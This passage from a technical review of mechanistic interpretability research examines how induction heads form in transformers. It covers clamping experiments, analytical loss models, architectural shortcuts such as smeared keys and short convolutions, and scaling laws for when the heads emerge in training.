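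The connections between the layers also overlap. Singh and colleagues left one head active in each layer and looked for pairs that did better than guessing between the two labels:

| Previous-token head | Induction heads it can support |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 1, 2 and 3 |
| 5 | 1 and 3 |

The best pair, previous-token head 2 with induction head 3, reached 90 percent. So no particular previous-token head has to form before an induction head does. If one previous-token head develops late, another may already provide the tag.

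The model doesn't need several induction heads to learn. Models trained with just one second-layer head switched on learned the task with any of the eight heads, though later than the full model did. Head 3 was the fastest alone and also the first to form in the full model. However, head 1, which formed second in the full model, was the third slowest alone. Head 3 may have helped it form in the full model, so the time at which a head forms is not a fixed property of that head.

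### More classes and more labels

Increasing either the number of character classes or the number of labels delays the phase change. The clamps reveal that the delays have different causes:

| Change to the data | Matching alone | Copying alone |
|---|---|---|
| More classes | Slower | About the same |
| More labels | About the same | Much slower |

Adding classes requires finer comparisons between characters, and adding labels requires the model to learn more outputs. With only the first layer supplied, both changes slowed the formation of the remaining parts, so the two causes could no longer be told apart.

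The two "about the same" results are less informative than the slowdowns because the clamps partly guarantee them. The copying clamp is restricted to the two labels in the context, however many others exist. The matching clamp points to the right label no matter how many classes the model would otherwise have to distinguish. The slowdowns mostly held across five sets of starting weights, but in some ordinary runs the model learned 15 labels as quickly as 10.

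Singh and colleagues suggest that a larger vocabulary might delay induction heads in language models by making copying harder. This is plausible, but a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens that differ widely in frequency is very different from a handful of equally common labels.

### A model with three nested steps

Reddy (2023), in *The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning*, reaches a similar circuit by a different method. The main model has two attention layers with one head each, followed by a three-layer classifier. It receives eight item-label pairs before the query, with labels drawn from a set of 32. Reddy varies the data mix to study when a model memorises labels instead of looking them up, but tracks how the induction head forms on data that favours looking them up.

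Accuracy again rises slowly before it jumps. Reddy tracked four quantities during training:

- the attention from each token to the one before it in the first layer
- the attention from the query to the right label in the second layer
- the total attention from the query to all the labels in the context
- the probability that the model outputs one of those labels

The total attention to labels and the probability of a context label rise during the slow phase. Choosing at random among the eight labels in the context raises accuracy from about 3 to 12.5 percent. Attention to the previous token and attention to the correct label appear together, only at the jump.

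Reddy built a simplified model to test whether learning to attend to labels is a step towards the induction head, as these curves suggest. The model has three attention parameters, one for previous-token attention, one for matching and one for a general preference for labels. The jump still occurred with the preference for labels fixed at zero, so the model doesn't need it.

Learning early on to output a label from the context evidently helps a lot but isn't required. Reddy removed the benefit of this simple strategy by using only eight labels, so that every context contained all of them. Only two of six runs then learned to use the context properly, and the other four settled on a worse solution.

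Reddy explains the jump with a formula for the loss that has one number for each step. Write $p$ for the strength of previous-token attention, $m$ for matching and $c$ for how well the classifier links each label's vector to the corresponding output. With $N$ pairs and $L$ labels,

$$y=m\,\frac{e^{p}}{e^{p}+N},\qquad z=c\,\frac{e^{y}-1}{e^{y}+2N},\qquad z'=c\,\frac{e^{y}}{e^{y}+2N}$$

$$\mathcal{L}=\log\!\left(1+(N-1)e^{-z}+(L-N)e^{-z'}\right)$$

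Here $y$ is the second layer's attention score for the correct label. The term with $z$ covers the wrong labels in the context, and the term with $z'$ covers the labels absent from it. The three steps are nested because $p$ affects the loss only through $m$, and $m$ only through $c$.

If all three numbers start at zero, only $c$ can move. Its initial growth rate is

$$\frac{L-N}{L(2N+1)}$$

which is 0.044 with 8 pairs and 32 labels. The growth rate of $m$ is zero at first, about 0.006 once $c$ reaches 1, and about 0.06 once $c$ reaches 10. This is the cliff in Reddy's account, where slow progress in the classifier eventually makes the loss very sensitive to attention. With only eight labels, the initial rate for $c$ is also zero, so the starting point is a saddle and training can leave it in a good or a bad direction.

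The formula also fixes the relation between $p$ and $m$:

$$p+\frac{e^{p}-1}{N}=\frac{m^2}{2}$$

With eight pairs, $m$ is 1.08 when $p$ reaches 0.5. The order is therefore classifier, matching, previous-token attention, as in the later theorem, whose three parameters correspond to Reddy's. But the order of the two attention steps reverses here too when measured by attention patterns. When half of a label's first-layer attention goes to the item before it, only 17 percent of the query's attention goes to the right label.

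### Where Reddy's model and the clamps differ

Singh and colleagues call Reddy's approach correlational and say that clamping reveals a different set of three subcircuits. Both points hold for Reddy's attention measures, which don't include copying. But Reddy also ran causal tests by fixing a parameter during training and by changing the data to remove the early strategy. The classifier in the nested formula is also a counterpart to copying.

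Reddy's formula and the toy product explain the plateau differently. In Reddy's formula, the classifier starts to be learned first, and learning each of the other steps depends on the step after it in the circuit. In the toy product, learning each part depends equally on the other two. The clamping results fit neither account exactly. Supplying copying in advance shortens the plateau a great deal, as Reddy's formula would suggest, but a short plateau remains because the first layer and matching also depend on each other.

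The number of labels has opposite effects in the two studies. Reddy's model gets an early training signal only when there are more labels than fit in the context, while extra labels make copying slower in Singh and colleagues' model. These findings are compatible because Singh and colleagues' main setting already has five labels for two places in the context. A few surplus labels may help the model start, but many more give it too much to learn.

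Reddy also points out that language models often use the same vectors to represent tokens at the input and the output, a practice called weight tying. This could align the classifier with the labels from the start and make the slow phase unnecessary. It would supply part of the copying step in advance, so weight tying alone may change when a model forms induction heads.

### Supplying parts in other models

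The clamping experiments used tiny models and sequences of five tokens, in which previous-token attention is useful only for induction. Each ordinary run took about seven minutes on a 2018 laptop. Clamping needs a new training run for each part, and each training step takes roughly three times as much compute as evaluating a checkpoint. Large models would therefore need a lot of compute unless the isolated parts learn quickly.

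*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) supplied the second half of the circuit and left the first layer to be learned, using a similar task with 12,800 classes. When the labels changed with every sequence, the model had difficulty leaving the plateau. The researchers then fixed its second attention layer and output weights at their values from the end of another run, in which each class always had the same label. With these weights fixed, the model quickly learned to use the context. Previous-token attention can therefore be the last part to form when the rest of the circuit is already in place.

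The supplied weights came from a run that did not end with an induction circuit. By the end of that run, the model had switched to copying each character's memorized label if that label appeared in the context. Its first-layer heads had shifted their attention from the previous token to their own position, while the second layer had changed little.

The researchers also took second-layer weights from a run whose data made induction useless, to rule out the possibility that the weights were left over from an earlier induction circuit. Weights taken between about 10 million and 32 million sequences into that run enabled the model to learn induction, while earlier and later ones did not. Parts of an induction circuit can therefore form for another purpose, but they may later become too specialised to reuse.

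The study extends the toy product to two strategies, $abc$ and $dbc$, which share $b$ and $c$ while $a$ and $d$ compete. The strategy with $a$ is faster to learn, but the one with $d$ is better in the long run. In simulations, $a$ grows first, helped by $b$ and $c$, and then shrinks as $d$ replaces it, much as the real model learns induction and later stops using it.

Supplying attention also removes the plateau on a task that doesn't involve induction. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, trained a one-layer transformer to add neighbouring numbers in a list. When they fixed the embeddings and attention weights at their final values, the rest of the model learned quickly with no significant plateau. Fixing the MLP or the embeddings alone did not help. Multiplying the attention to the right positions by ten from the start also sped up learning, and reducing it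 slowed learning. The lack of a plateau matches the smooth curve Singh and colleagues found when they supplied matching, although a single layer can't show how two attention steps depend on each other.

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test in a language model, without further training, in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*. They took the output of layer 4 from a model with a billion weights at step 5,000, when that layer contained previous-token heads but neither it nor any earlier layer had strong induction heads. They then inserted this output into the same model at its random starting weights. The highest prefix-matching score in the later layers rose only from 0.076 to 0.122, so previous-token information does not produce an induction head until the later layers have learned to use it.

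The three heads with the highest scores after the insertion also ranked among the top five at the end of normal training. Random starting weights may therefore make some heads slightly better at matching from the beginning, and previous-token information may help determine which of them become induction heads. However, the inserted output also contained everything else the first layers had computed by step 5,000, so previous-token information may account for only part of the increase.

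## Can an induction head form without a previous-token head?

An induction head can form without a previous-token head if the model has another way to give each position information about the token before it. Olsson and colleagues showed this by building that information into the attention mechanism.

### Keys that include the previous token

An ordinary head scores a position using only the vectors at that position and at the current one. Olsson and colleagues gave each head $h$ one extra trainable number, $\alpha^h$, and replaced every key with a mixture of itself and the key before it:

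$$k_j^h \;\leftarrow\; \sigma(\alpha^h)\,k_j^h+\big(1-\sigma(\alpha^h)\big)\,k_{j-1}^h$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ keeps the mixing weight between 0 and 1. The mixed key is called a smeared key. The mixing doesn't change the values, so a head can attend to B because A came before it and still copy B.

In the Mina example, a mixing weight of 0.1 makes the key of "Okafor" nine-tenths "Mina". A single layer then produces the same attention as the two-layer circuit, with 0.93 on "Okafor". At a mixing weight of 0.5, which corresponds to $\alpha=0$, "Okafor" gets 0.31, the same as each "Mina", compared with 0.18 when the previous-token head is untrained. This advantage grows with the length of the text, because the untrained head spreads its attention evenly and gives the preceding token a share of only $1/t$ at position $t$, while the smeared key still gives it one-half.

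Olsson and colleagues trained one-layer and two-layer models with smeared keys on the same schedule as their small ordinary models. The one-layer model developed the in-context learning that ordinary one-layer models never acquire, and the two-layer model developed it earlier than the ordinary two-layer model did. The paper also mentions larger models, but the smeared-key models it describes have at most two layers. The statement in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that the transition moves earlier in deeper models therefore rests on the two-layer result.

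Smeared keys supply previous-token information in the form that the head's queries already compare against, so the head doesn't have to learn to read what another head wrote. This may be why smeared keys made the phase change happen earlier, whereas clamping previous-token attention alone barely shortened the plateau in Singh and colleagues' small transformer.

### Shifted keys and short convolutions

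Several later architectures use the same idea to improve language models. A team at the Chinese company Baichuan, Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling*, mixed the values as well as the keys:

$$\hat K_i=\alpha_1K_i+\alpha_2K_{i-1},\qquad \hat V_i=\beta_1V_i+\beta_2V_{i-1}$$

An induction head needs the preceding token's key and the current token's value, so the ideal setting is $\alpha_1=0$, $\alpha_2=1$, $\beta_1=1$, $\beta_2=0$. One such head can provably implement an idealised induction head exactly. The two-layer construction used for comparison needs vectors twice as wide and only approximates the same function, because its first layer never attends purely to the preceding token.

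They also measured how quickly models learn induction, using random sequences from a vocabulary of 8,000 tokens in which every repeated token had the same successor as before. A standard one-layer model had difficulty learning the task. A standard two-layer model and a one-layer model with shifted keys and values both learned it perfectly, but the shifted model learned much faster despite having half as many weights. A standard four-layer model learned no faster than the two-layer one, so the standard models are probably slower because they have to coordinate their layers, not because they have too few.

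The speed-up seems specific to induction. Shifting neither helped nor hurt on a task that required memorising which token follows each of about 200 pairs. Xu and colleagues also point out that the mixing weights start at random values, so some heads begin close to the induction setting. For example, if $\alpha_1$ and $\beta_1$ are uniform between 0 and 1, a given head has a 4 percent chance of starting with $\alpha_1$ below 0.2 and $\beta_1$ above 0.8, and a layer of 20 heads has a 56 percent chance of containing at least one such head. Such a model could begin to use induction before it has learned bigrams, which would reverse the usual order, although the experiments didn't test this on text.

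*Momentum Attention* (Maitra, 2026) adds to each query and key $\gamma$ times its difference from the previous token's query or key. A one-layer model with this change reached 83.4 percent on a recall task, compared with 1.2 percent for a standard one. The paper's explanation is less convincing than the result. The paper attributes the gain to the term that compares the token before the query with the token before the attended position, but this term favours an earlier A that had the same predecessor, not the B after it. Induction needs a comparison between the current token and the attended token's predecessor, and that term has the coefficient $-\gamma(1+\gamma)$. For positive $\gamma$, the head would have to learn a reversed match, in which identical tokens lower the query-key dot product.

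Other models mix neighbouring positions outside attention. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) introduces Canon layers, which add a weighted combination of the current vector and the three before it:

$$h'_t=h_t+\mathrm{conv}\big(h_t,h_{t-1},h_{t-2},h_{t-3}\big)$$

A Canon layer is a short convolution, meaning that it applies the same small set of weights at every position. In a test of recall over 500 tokens, a one-layer transformer with a Canon layer succeeded with vectors of width 16, as did an ordinary two-layer transformer. An ordinary one-layer transformer needed a width of 128.

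Canon layers did not always make simple retrieval appear earlier in deeper models. On a task in which the model looks up a node's successor in a list of links, the learning curves for one-step lookups were nearly identical with and without Canon layers. According to the paper, a model with at least eight layers can easily learn a one-step lookup either way. But each node's name had five to seven tokens, so a four-token window couldn't carry a whole name to its successor. The test therefore doesn't show what happens when a convolution supplies everything that a previous-token head would.

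These experiments also support the earlier suggestion that positional information is a prerequisite. Without positional encodings, the ordinary transformer scored close to zero on the paper's tasks. With Canon layers added, but still no positional encodings, it matched models that had both. Much of the need for positional information therefore seems to come from having to locate nearby tokens. *Physics of Language Models* (2026), a follow-up with models of up to 8 billion weights, describes the convolution as taking over such local work from attention. It also finds that most of the benefit comes from Canon layers beyond the first few, so induction alone can't explain their overall gains.

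### Where the convolution puts the information

*Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models* (2025) studied how two other architectures with short convolutions recall the value that followed a given key in a list of key-value pairs. The researchers corrupted a key, then restored the convolution's output at particular positions to find where information about the key had moved.

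In Based, which combines short convolutions with a form of attention that takes less compute, the convolution moved the key's identity to its value, just as a previous-token head would. In Mamba, which replaces attention with a running summary of the text, only one of ten working checkpoints did this. In the other nine, the first layer's convolution moved that information past the value to the next key. A convolution that reaches back two places from there covers both the key and its value, so it can join them at that position.

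Recording A at B's position is therefore only one way to store the association. A later position can instead hold information about both tokens, as long as the model can retrieve B from it when A appears again.

### What the one-layer proof rules out

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, prove that a one-layer transformer can solve induction only if its size grows with the sequence. If it has $h$ heads, vectors of width $m$ and $p$ bits of precision, then for sequences of length $n$

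$$hmp=\Omega(n)$$

meaning that the product must grow at least in proportion to $n$. With two layers, one head per layer, a fixed width and a precision of order $\log n$ are enough.

The proof turns the transformer into a way of sending messages. Alice has a list of $k$ bits, and Bob wants to know one of them. Only Alice can send a message, and she doesn't know which one Bob wants, so her message must contain at least $k$ bits.

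Suppose Alice's bits are 1, 0, 1, 1 and Bob wants the third. Together they build the sequence "0 1 0 0 ? 1 0 1 ?". Alice's bits fill the even places, and Bob fills the odd ones with zeros, except for a question mark before the bit he wants and another at the end. An induction head at the final question mark would find the earlier one and output the 1 after it, which is the bit Bob wants.

In a one-layer transformer, each key and value depends only on its own token and position. Alice can therefore compute her tokens' total contribution to a head without knowing Bob's tokens. She sends him the weighted average of her values and the logarithm of their total weight, about $m+1$ numbers per head. Bob adds his own tokens' contribution and computes the output. If the transformer always gives the right answer, these numbers must contain all $k$ bits, so $hmp$ must grow with $k$.

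This argument doesn't apply to smeared keys, because the key at each of Alice's positions would include Bob's token from the position before, and she could no longer compute her contribution alone. It doesn't apply to Canon layers for the same reason, so they don't contradict the theorem.

The theorem also doesn't rule out that some ordinary one-layer transformers can solve induction at a fixed length. The one-layer models of Olsson and colleagues had 12 heads that together passed on about 768 numbers, or roughly 12,000 bits at 16 bits each. Alice's half of an 8,192-token sequence contains only about 4,100 bits, so the bound is too weak to explain why those models failed.

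A better explanation is that a single layer can't direct its attention to B. *Phase Space Attention* (2026) considers sequences in which the tokens at the target and the other candidate positions are drawn independently at random. Only the preceding token distinguishes the target, and an ordinary attention score doesn't depend on that token. The paper proves that induction accuracy with such scores is at most of order $1/T$ for sequences of length $T$, regardless of width or precision.

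A wide enough one-layer model can still avoid the problem by collecting most of the context in one vector and using its MLP to pick out the answer. *Physics of Language Models* suggests that this is how an ordinary one-layer transformer of width 128 recalls sequences of 500 tokens. The transformer solves the task without forming an induction head, since no head attends to the correct token.

The theorem is about what a model can represent, so it doesn't show which part of a two-layer circuit forms first. It also doesn't require the first layer to contain a previous-token head.

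### Items and labels in the same token

Some artificial tasks remove the need for a previous-token head by presenting each item and its label as one token. In *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization*, Nguyen and Reddy (2024) do this by joining each item's vector to its label. The query is an item with its label left blank. A one-layer transformer can then match the query to the item part of each token and copy the label part, as an induction head does.

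When items and labels are separate tokens, the first layer has to join them. *Beyond Induction Heads* (2025) found that the first layer of a two-layer model combined each item and its label into a single representation, and the second layer copied the label from it.

Learning in the one-layer model is still abrupt. To explain why, Nguyen and Reddy reduce attention to two numbers, $\beta$ for matching and $w$ for copying, alongside an MLP that can memorise labels. Early in training, with $N$ pairs in the context,

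$$\frac{dw}{dt}=\frac{c_1}{N}\left(e^{\beta}-c_2w\right),\qquad \frac{d\beta}{dt}=\frac{c_1}{N}\,w\,e^{\beta}$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ depend on how much the MLP has memorised. If $w$ and $\beta$ both start at zero, only $w$ can move at first, as with the classifier in Reddy's earlier model. Before any memorisation, $c_1$ and $c_2$ are both one-half. Solving the equations with these values gives a time of about $1.1N$ for copying to reach 1/2 and $1.8N$ for matching.

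Copying therefore comes before matching even without a previous-token step. Both take time proportional to $N$, whereas matching took time proportional to $N^2$ in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, where labels were separate from their items. The two tasks differ in other ways, but this difference in timing is consistent with the earlier calculation that matching speeds up when something else has already linked each label to its item.

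Copying gets this head start only if the average of the labels carries some information. With two labels, the more common one in a random context is slightly more likely to be right. Nguyen and Reddy found that the early push on $w$ disappeared when every context contained equal numbers of both labels. Training could then lead either to the correct solution or to a worse one, depending on the starting values.

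### Matching by position

A trained transformer can also find B without storing anything about A at B's position. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence in GPT-2 of a reversed circuit that does this. An early head copies the position of the previous A, and a later head adds one to get B's position, which researchers call pointer arithmetic.

The later head can add one by rotating a vector. Suppose part of the encoding of position $r$ is the pair $(\cos\omega r,\ \sin\omega r)$. Rotating the pair by the angle $\omega$ gives the encoding of $r+1$, and its dot product with the encoding of position $s$ is

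$$\cos\big(\omega(r+1-s)\big)$$

This is largest at $s=r+1$, the position of B. The cosine repeats, so a model needs several frequencies to single out one position in a long text. The same rotation works for every $r$, so the head doesn't have to learn each position separately.

*Induction heads—illustrated* explains that in models that add positional information only to queries and keys, heads can use positions to determine where to attend but can't pass them on as values. A model might still compute positions and write them into the residual stream, but the author knew of no case in which induction heads formed that way.

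GPT-2 Small has heads that could do the first step of induction without a previous-token head. According to *duplicate token neurons in the first layer of gpt 2*, three heads in the model's first layer attend almost entirely to tokens identical to the current one. One of them, head 0.1, favours nearby copies, so it would often pass on the position of a recent occurrence. The post suggests that neurons that detect duplicates may help with induction later in the model, but it doesn't trace a complete circuit.

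### Duplicate-token heads in OLMoE

The strongest evidence that duplicate-token heads contribute to induction in a larger model comes from OLMoE. Xu found that its two strongest early induction heads turned into duplicate-token heads. By the end of training, one of them, L6·H1, attended to earlier copies of the current token 226 times as much as baseline, and removing it still lowered accuracy on the artificial induction task by 3.1 percentage points.

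Another head, L3·H15, was a duplicate-token head at every checkpoint and never showed the induction pattern, so a screen for heads that attend to B would miss it. Removing it lowered accuracy by 3.2 points, compared with about 0.5 points for random heads in the same layer. The model's accuracy was only about 4 to 5 percent, so L3·H15 and the head described before it each accounted for more than half of its correct answers. Removing a former induction head that now attended mainly to the first token lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points.

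Xu concludes that finding duplicates is a step in the induction circuit. The knock-outs show that duplicate-token heads matter, but not how later heads use their output. In the textbook circuit, the induction head does the matching itself and needs no duplicate-token head. Pointer arithmetic needs one, but OLMoE applies its positional encodings only to queries and keys, so the model would first have to reconstruct the positions. The duplicate-token heads might instead signal that the current token has occurred before, which could make later heads rely more on the context. OLMoE also has dozens of previous-token heads, so the duplicate-token heads may work alongside them. Removing both kinds of head, separately and together, would show whether either could support induction alone.

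Even in a small model, the textbook path accounts for only part of what induction heads do. *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* tested explanations of these heads by replacing the activations each explanation treated as irrelevant with activations from other inputs. An account close to the textbook one explained 35 percent of the loss, and a somewhat more general one explained 89 percent.

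### The strict requirement

For a head to attend to B because A came before it, its attention score at B must depend on the token before B. This information can enter through the key or the query. A previous-token head, a smeared key or a convolution adds it to B's key, while pointer arithmetic puts the position after A into the query. Models can avoid this requirement only by retrieving B in some other way, as Mamba does when it stores the pair at a later position.

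In an ordinary transformer that doesn't write positions into its residual stream, an earlier head usually has to supply information about the previous token. That head doesn't have to attend only to that token, especially early in training, when evenly spread attention is enough for matching to begin. The finished circuit needs a much stronger signal, but several heads that each attend partly to the previous token could provide it together.

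## Does formation come at the same point in training for every model size?

Olsson and colleagues saw the phase change at about the same point, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, in models with 13 million to 13 billion weights, not counting embeddings. For the largest models, that is 1 or 2 percent of the way through training. Later experiments suggest that this timing depends heavily on the training settings these models shared.

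### One recipe at many sizes

All of these models used sequences of 8,192 tokens, a vocabulary of about 65,000 tokens and, early in training, 128 sequences (about a million tokens) per weight update. Comparing the sizes therefore can't show whether any of these settings affects timing.

The agreement between sizes is also only approximate, because the larger models' snapshots are far apart. For the six larger models, the researchers saved a snapshot each time the number of updates doubled, at about 1.1, 2.1 and 4.3 billion tokens. The two largest models processed more tokens per update after 2.1 billion, so their next snapshot came even later. If one model formed its induction heads at 2.3 billion tokens and another at 4.1 billion, we could not tell them apart from the snapshots. The small models have a snapshot about every 50 million tokens, and the paper puts their phase change at 1 to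 3 billion tokens, somewhat earlier than the general window. The learning rate was still rising during the first 1.5 billion tokens, which overlaps with that range.

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) looked for the same pattern in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. At each checkpoint, they identified the heads that a model used for two simple tasks, such as choosing the right name to complete a sentence, and added up how strongly those heads behaved like induction heads. In most of the models, this behaviour emerged soon after 2 billion tokens. Pythia has checkpoints at updates 512 and 1,000 but none in between, so the behaviour could have begun to emerge anywhere from 1.1 to 2.1 billion tokens.

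Beyond a certain size, larger models didn't learn the tasks any faster. On the name task, the models with 6.9 billion and 12 billion weights learned at about the same pace as the one with 160 million, and more slowly than those in between.

Every Pythia model trains on 2.1 million tokens per update. When the batch size is fixed, tokens and updates increase together, so neither family of models can show whether the number of tokens or the number of updates determines when induction heads form.

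### Varying the batch and the context

In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) separated the effect of the number of training tokens from that of the number of updates by varying batch size and context length. They trained GPT-2-style models with 50, 125 and 350 million parameters, each on a billion tokens of English web text. For the smallest model, which has two layers, they varied the batch size from 4 to 512 sequences with a context length of 1,024 tokens, and the context length from 4 to 2,048 tokens with a batch size of 16. They tried seven settings for each of the other two sizes. They also included six Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, all with a batch size of 1,024 and a context length of 2,048. Models with context lengths of 16 tokens or fewer never formed induction heads, which left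 35 models to analyse.

The researchers tracked the highest prefix-matching score of any head and fitted three straight segments to the curve, one each for the flat start, the steep rise and the final plateau. The emergence point is where the first two segments meet, when the score is just beginning to climb and the head is still weak.

A regression then related the number of updates at emergence to batch size, context length and model size, all on logarithmic scales. The coefficient for model size was −0.003 (p = 0.97), which is no evidence that size matters, but the 95 percent confidence interval of −0.13 to 0.125 doesn't rule out an effect. The largest model is about 140 times the size of the smallest, so it could need anywhere from about half as many updates as the smallest to nearly twice as many. Above 350 million weights, the evidence comes only from Pythia, with a single combination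 of batch size and context length.

Without model size, the fitted law is

$$U=\frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}},\qquad N=U\,B\,C=e^{13.26}\,B^{0.63}\,C^{0.38}$$

where $U$ is the number of updates at emergence, $N$ the number of tokens, $B$ the number of sequences per batch and $C$ the context length in tokens. The constant $e^{13.26}$ is about 574,000.

For a batch of 16 and a context of 1,024, $B^{0.63}$ is 5.74 and $C^{0.38}$ is 13.9, so $N$ is about 46 million tokens. For Pythia's batch of 1,024 and context of 2,048, the two factors are 78.8 and 18.1, so $N$ is about 820 million tokens.

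| | Batch 16, context 1,024 | Batch 1,024, context 2,048 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per update | 16,384 | 2,097,152 |
| Updates at emergence | 2,800 | 390 |
| Tokens at emergence | 46 million | 820 million |

The second model forms induction heads after one-seventh as many updates but 18 times as many tokens, so whether it forms them earlier depends on whether training is measured in updates or tokens.

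The fitted exponent implies that doubling the batch size alone reduces the number of updates before induction heads emerge by 23 percent and raises the number of tokens by 55 percent. A larger batch gives a less noisy estimate of the gradient, so each update helps more, but not twice as much. The token count at emergence would stay the same if every extra token helped as much as the first, and the number of updates would stay the same if extra tokens didn't help at all.

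### How far the law can be trusted

Aoyama and colleagues report a correlation of 0.986 between the predicted and observed numbers of tokens. This makes the law look more accurate than it is, because both numbers depend on the tokens per update, which vary by a factor of about 4,000. In the six settings in the table below, the tokens per update alone correlate at 0.98 with the tokens at emergence, on logarithmic scales. A rule that induction heads always form after the same number of updates would therefore have almost as high a correlation.

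In a harder test, the researchers fitted the law to 80 percent of the models and predicted updates for the rest, over five rounds. The law explained between 77 and 93 percent of the variance in the models left out, and including model size made almost no difference.

They also trained six settings with two more random seeds each. The seed changes the timing by far less than the settings do:

| Batch | Context | Updates at emergence, mean of three seeds | Spread between seeds | Updates predicted by the law |
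|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 20,300 | 15% | 15,600 |
| 16 | 256 | 6,700 | 16% | 6,600 |
| 16 | 1,024 | 3,200 | 7% | 2,800 |
| 16 | 2,048 | 2,900 | 2% | 1,800 |
| 128 | 1,024 | 970 | 5% | 1,300 |
| 512 | 1,024 | 810 | 8% | 780 |

The means are geometric, and the spread is one standard deviation. Some of the agreement may come from the spacing of the checkpoints, which is 10 million tokens between 10 million and 100 million tokens of training, and 100 million tokens after that.

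The table also shows that increasing the batch size helps less when the batch is already large. Going from 16 to 128 sequences reduces the updates needed for formation by 70 percent, whereas the law predicts 54 percent. Going from 128 to 512 reduces them by only 16 percent, whereas the law predicts 40 percent. The law's single exponent is therefore an average over a curve that flattens. Aoyama and colleagues connect the flattening to a critical batch size, beyond which more data per update hardly improves the gradient. They also found that emergence after fewer updates did not always mean a better model. With training fixed at a billion tokens, the final loss was lowest with a batch of 64.

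The exponent for the batch depends on which settings go into the fit. It averages −0.47 when only these six settings are used, with a standard deviation of 0.03 between seeds, compared with −0.37 for all 35 models. These six-setting fits are still informative because they include no Pythia models, yet their average parameters predict an onset at 0.69 billion tokens for Pythia, reasonably close to the full law's 0.82 billion.

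The law is less accurate for models that weren't used to fit it. In the two-layer language model of Hoogland and colleagues, which processed about 100,000 tokens per update, prefix matching began to rise sharply after about 0.87 billion tokens, whereas the law predicts 0.12 to 0.24 billion for any context length from 128 to 2,048. The small models of Olsson and colleagues went through the phase change at 1 to 3 billion tokens, whereas the law predicts 0.37 billion for their settings.

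Some of this discrepancy must come from comparing the onset of a phase change with the bulk of it, which comes later. But the models and their training also differed. At 0.37 billion tokens, Olsson and colleagues' models had reached only about a quarter of their peak learning rate, and their context was four times longer than any in the regression. Hoogland and colleagues' model had no MLPs, a vocabulary one-tenth the size and far fewer weights than the smallest model in the regression. The "constant" of 574,000 probably depends on settings that Aoyama and colleagues didn't vary.

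### Onset and threshold in billion-weight models

Xu's formation dates look much later than the law's. Xu's are about 6 billion tokens for Pythia 1B, 10 to 23 billion for OLMo 1B and at most 20 billion for OLMoE. All three models use about a billion weights per token, so size can't explain the differences between their dates.

The strongest induction head in the final Pythia model, the fifth head of the fifth layer (L4·H4 when counting from zero), shows how much the definition matters. The last column estimates its attention to the right token, assuming that it spreads the rest evenly:

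| Tokens (billions) | Selectivity | Attention to the right token |
|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 1.0 | 0.4% |
| 0.54 | 0.2 | 0.1% |
| 1.07 | 3.9 | 1.5% |
| 6.3 | 172 | 40% |
| 21 | 151 | 37% |
| 300 | 182 | 42% |

The head begins to favour the right token between 0.54 and 1.07 billion tokens. The law's prediction of 0.82 billion falls within that range, though the fit included Pythia 1B. By Xu's criterion of 50 times the baseline, the same head forms at 6.3 billion tokens, almost eight times the law's prediction.

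Much of that gap comes from missing data. Xu's extra checkpoint at 2.1 billion tokens has a strong head that the paper doesn't identify. If that head was L4·H4, it crossed the threshold between 1.07 and 2.1 billion tokens. That would also fit the finding by Tigges and colleagues that induction heads in most Pythia models emerge soon after 2 billion tokens.

Xu's checkpoints for the other two models, OLMo and OLMoE, start too late to date the onset. OLMo processes about 2.1 million tokens per update and OLMoE about 4.2 million. With a context of 2,048 or 4,096 tokens, the law predicts onsets at 0.7 to 0.8 billion tokens for OLMo and 1.1 to 1.3 billion for OLMoE, but the first checkpoints are at 2 billion and 20 billion tokens, respectively. Xu's dates are therefore consistent with the law but can't confirm it. They may reflect a real difference in how quickly the heads strengthen after the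 onset, because OLMo took until 23 billion tokens to get a third strong head, while Pythia had five by 6.3 billion.

The delay between induction heads starting to form and becoming useful also depends on the training settings. Aoyama and colleagues repeated their regression using the point when the model's top prediction on a repeated sequence starts to be correct. This point comes after about three times as many updates as the rise in prefix matching with a batch size of 16 and a context length of 1,024, but only about 10 percent later than the rise with Pythia's settings.

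They also measured how much each head raises the logit of the correct token, and this began to rise at nearly the same time as prefix matching. A head can't selectively raise that logit until it attends to the correct token, so this measure alone doesn't show when copying forms. The timing therefore doesn't contradict the theoretical result that copying forms first.

### Why a longer context can speed up or delay formation

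According to the law, doubling the context reduces the number of updates by 35 percent. Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, found the opposite. Their transformers saw a list of key-value pairs, such as "Y I A X U R Z Y C A", followed by one of the keys, here "Z", and had to output its value, "Y". The pairings changed with every sequence. The number of training steps needed to reach 5 percent accuracy followed

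$$T_{\text{plateau}}=0.55\,N_{\text{tokens}}^{0.79}\,N_{\text{pairs}}^{2.25}$$

where $N_{\text{tokens}}$ is the size of the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 256, the formula gives about 22,000 steps for 16 pairs and 107,000 for 32. Doubling the vocabulary adds about 70 percent.

The exponent of 2.25 is close to the $N^2$ growth proved for simplified transformers, even though these models had MLPs and normalisation layers. Zucchet and colleagues suggest that the exponent is so high because the model has to learn two attention patterns together, each of which gets harder to learn as length increases. In their measurements, the two patterns also strengthened at the same time, with a single drop in the loss.

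They explain the effect of length with a smaller model that has only one attention pattern to learn. Its task is to apply a fixed linear transformation to one particular token out of $T$ and ignore the rest. Write $w$ for the progress of the output weights, $\Delta a$ for the extra attention score of the relevant token and $d$ for the length of the token vectors. Near the start of training,

$$\frac{dw}{dt}\approx\frac{1+\Delta a}{\sqrt d\,T},\qquad \frac{d\Delta a}{dt}\approx\frac{w}{\sqrt d\,T}$$

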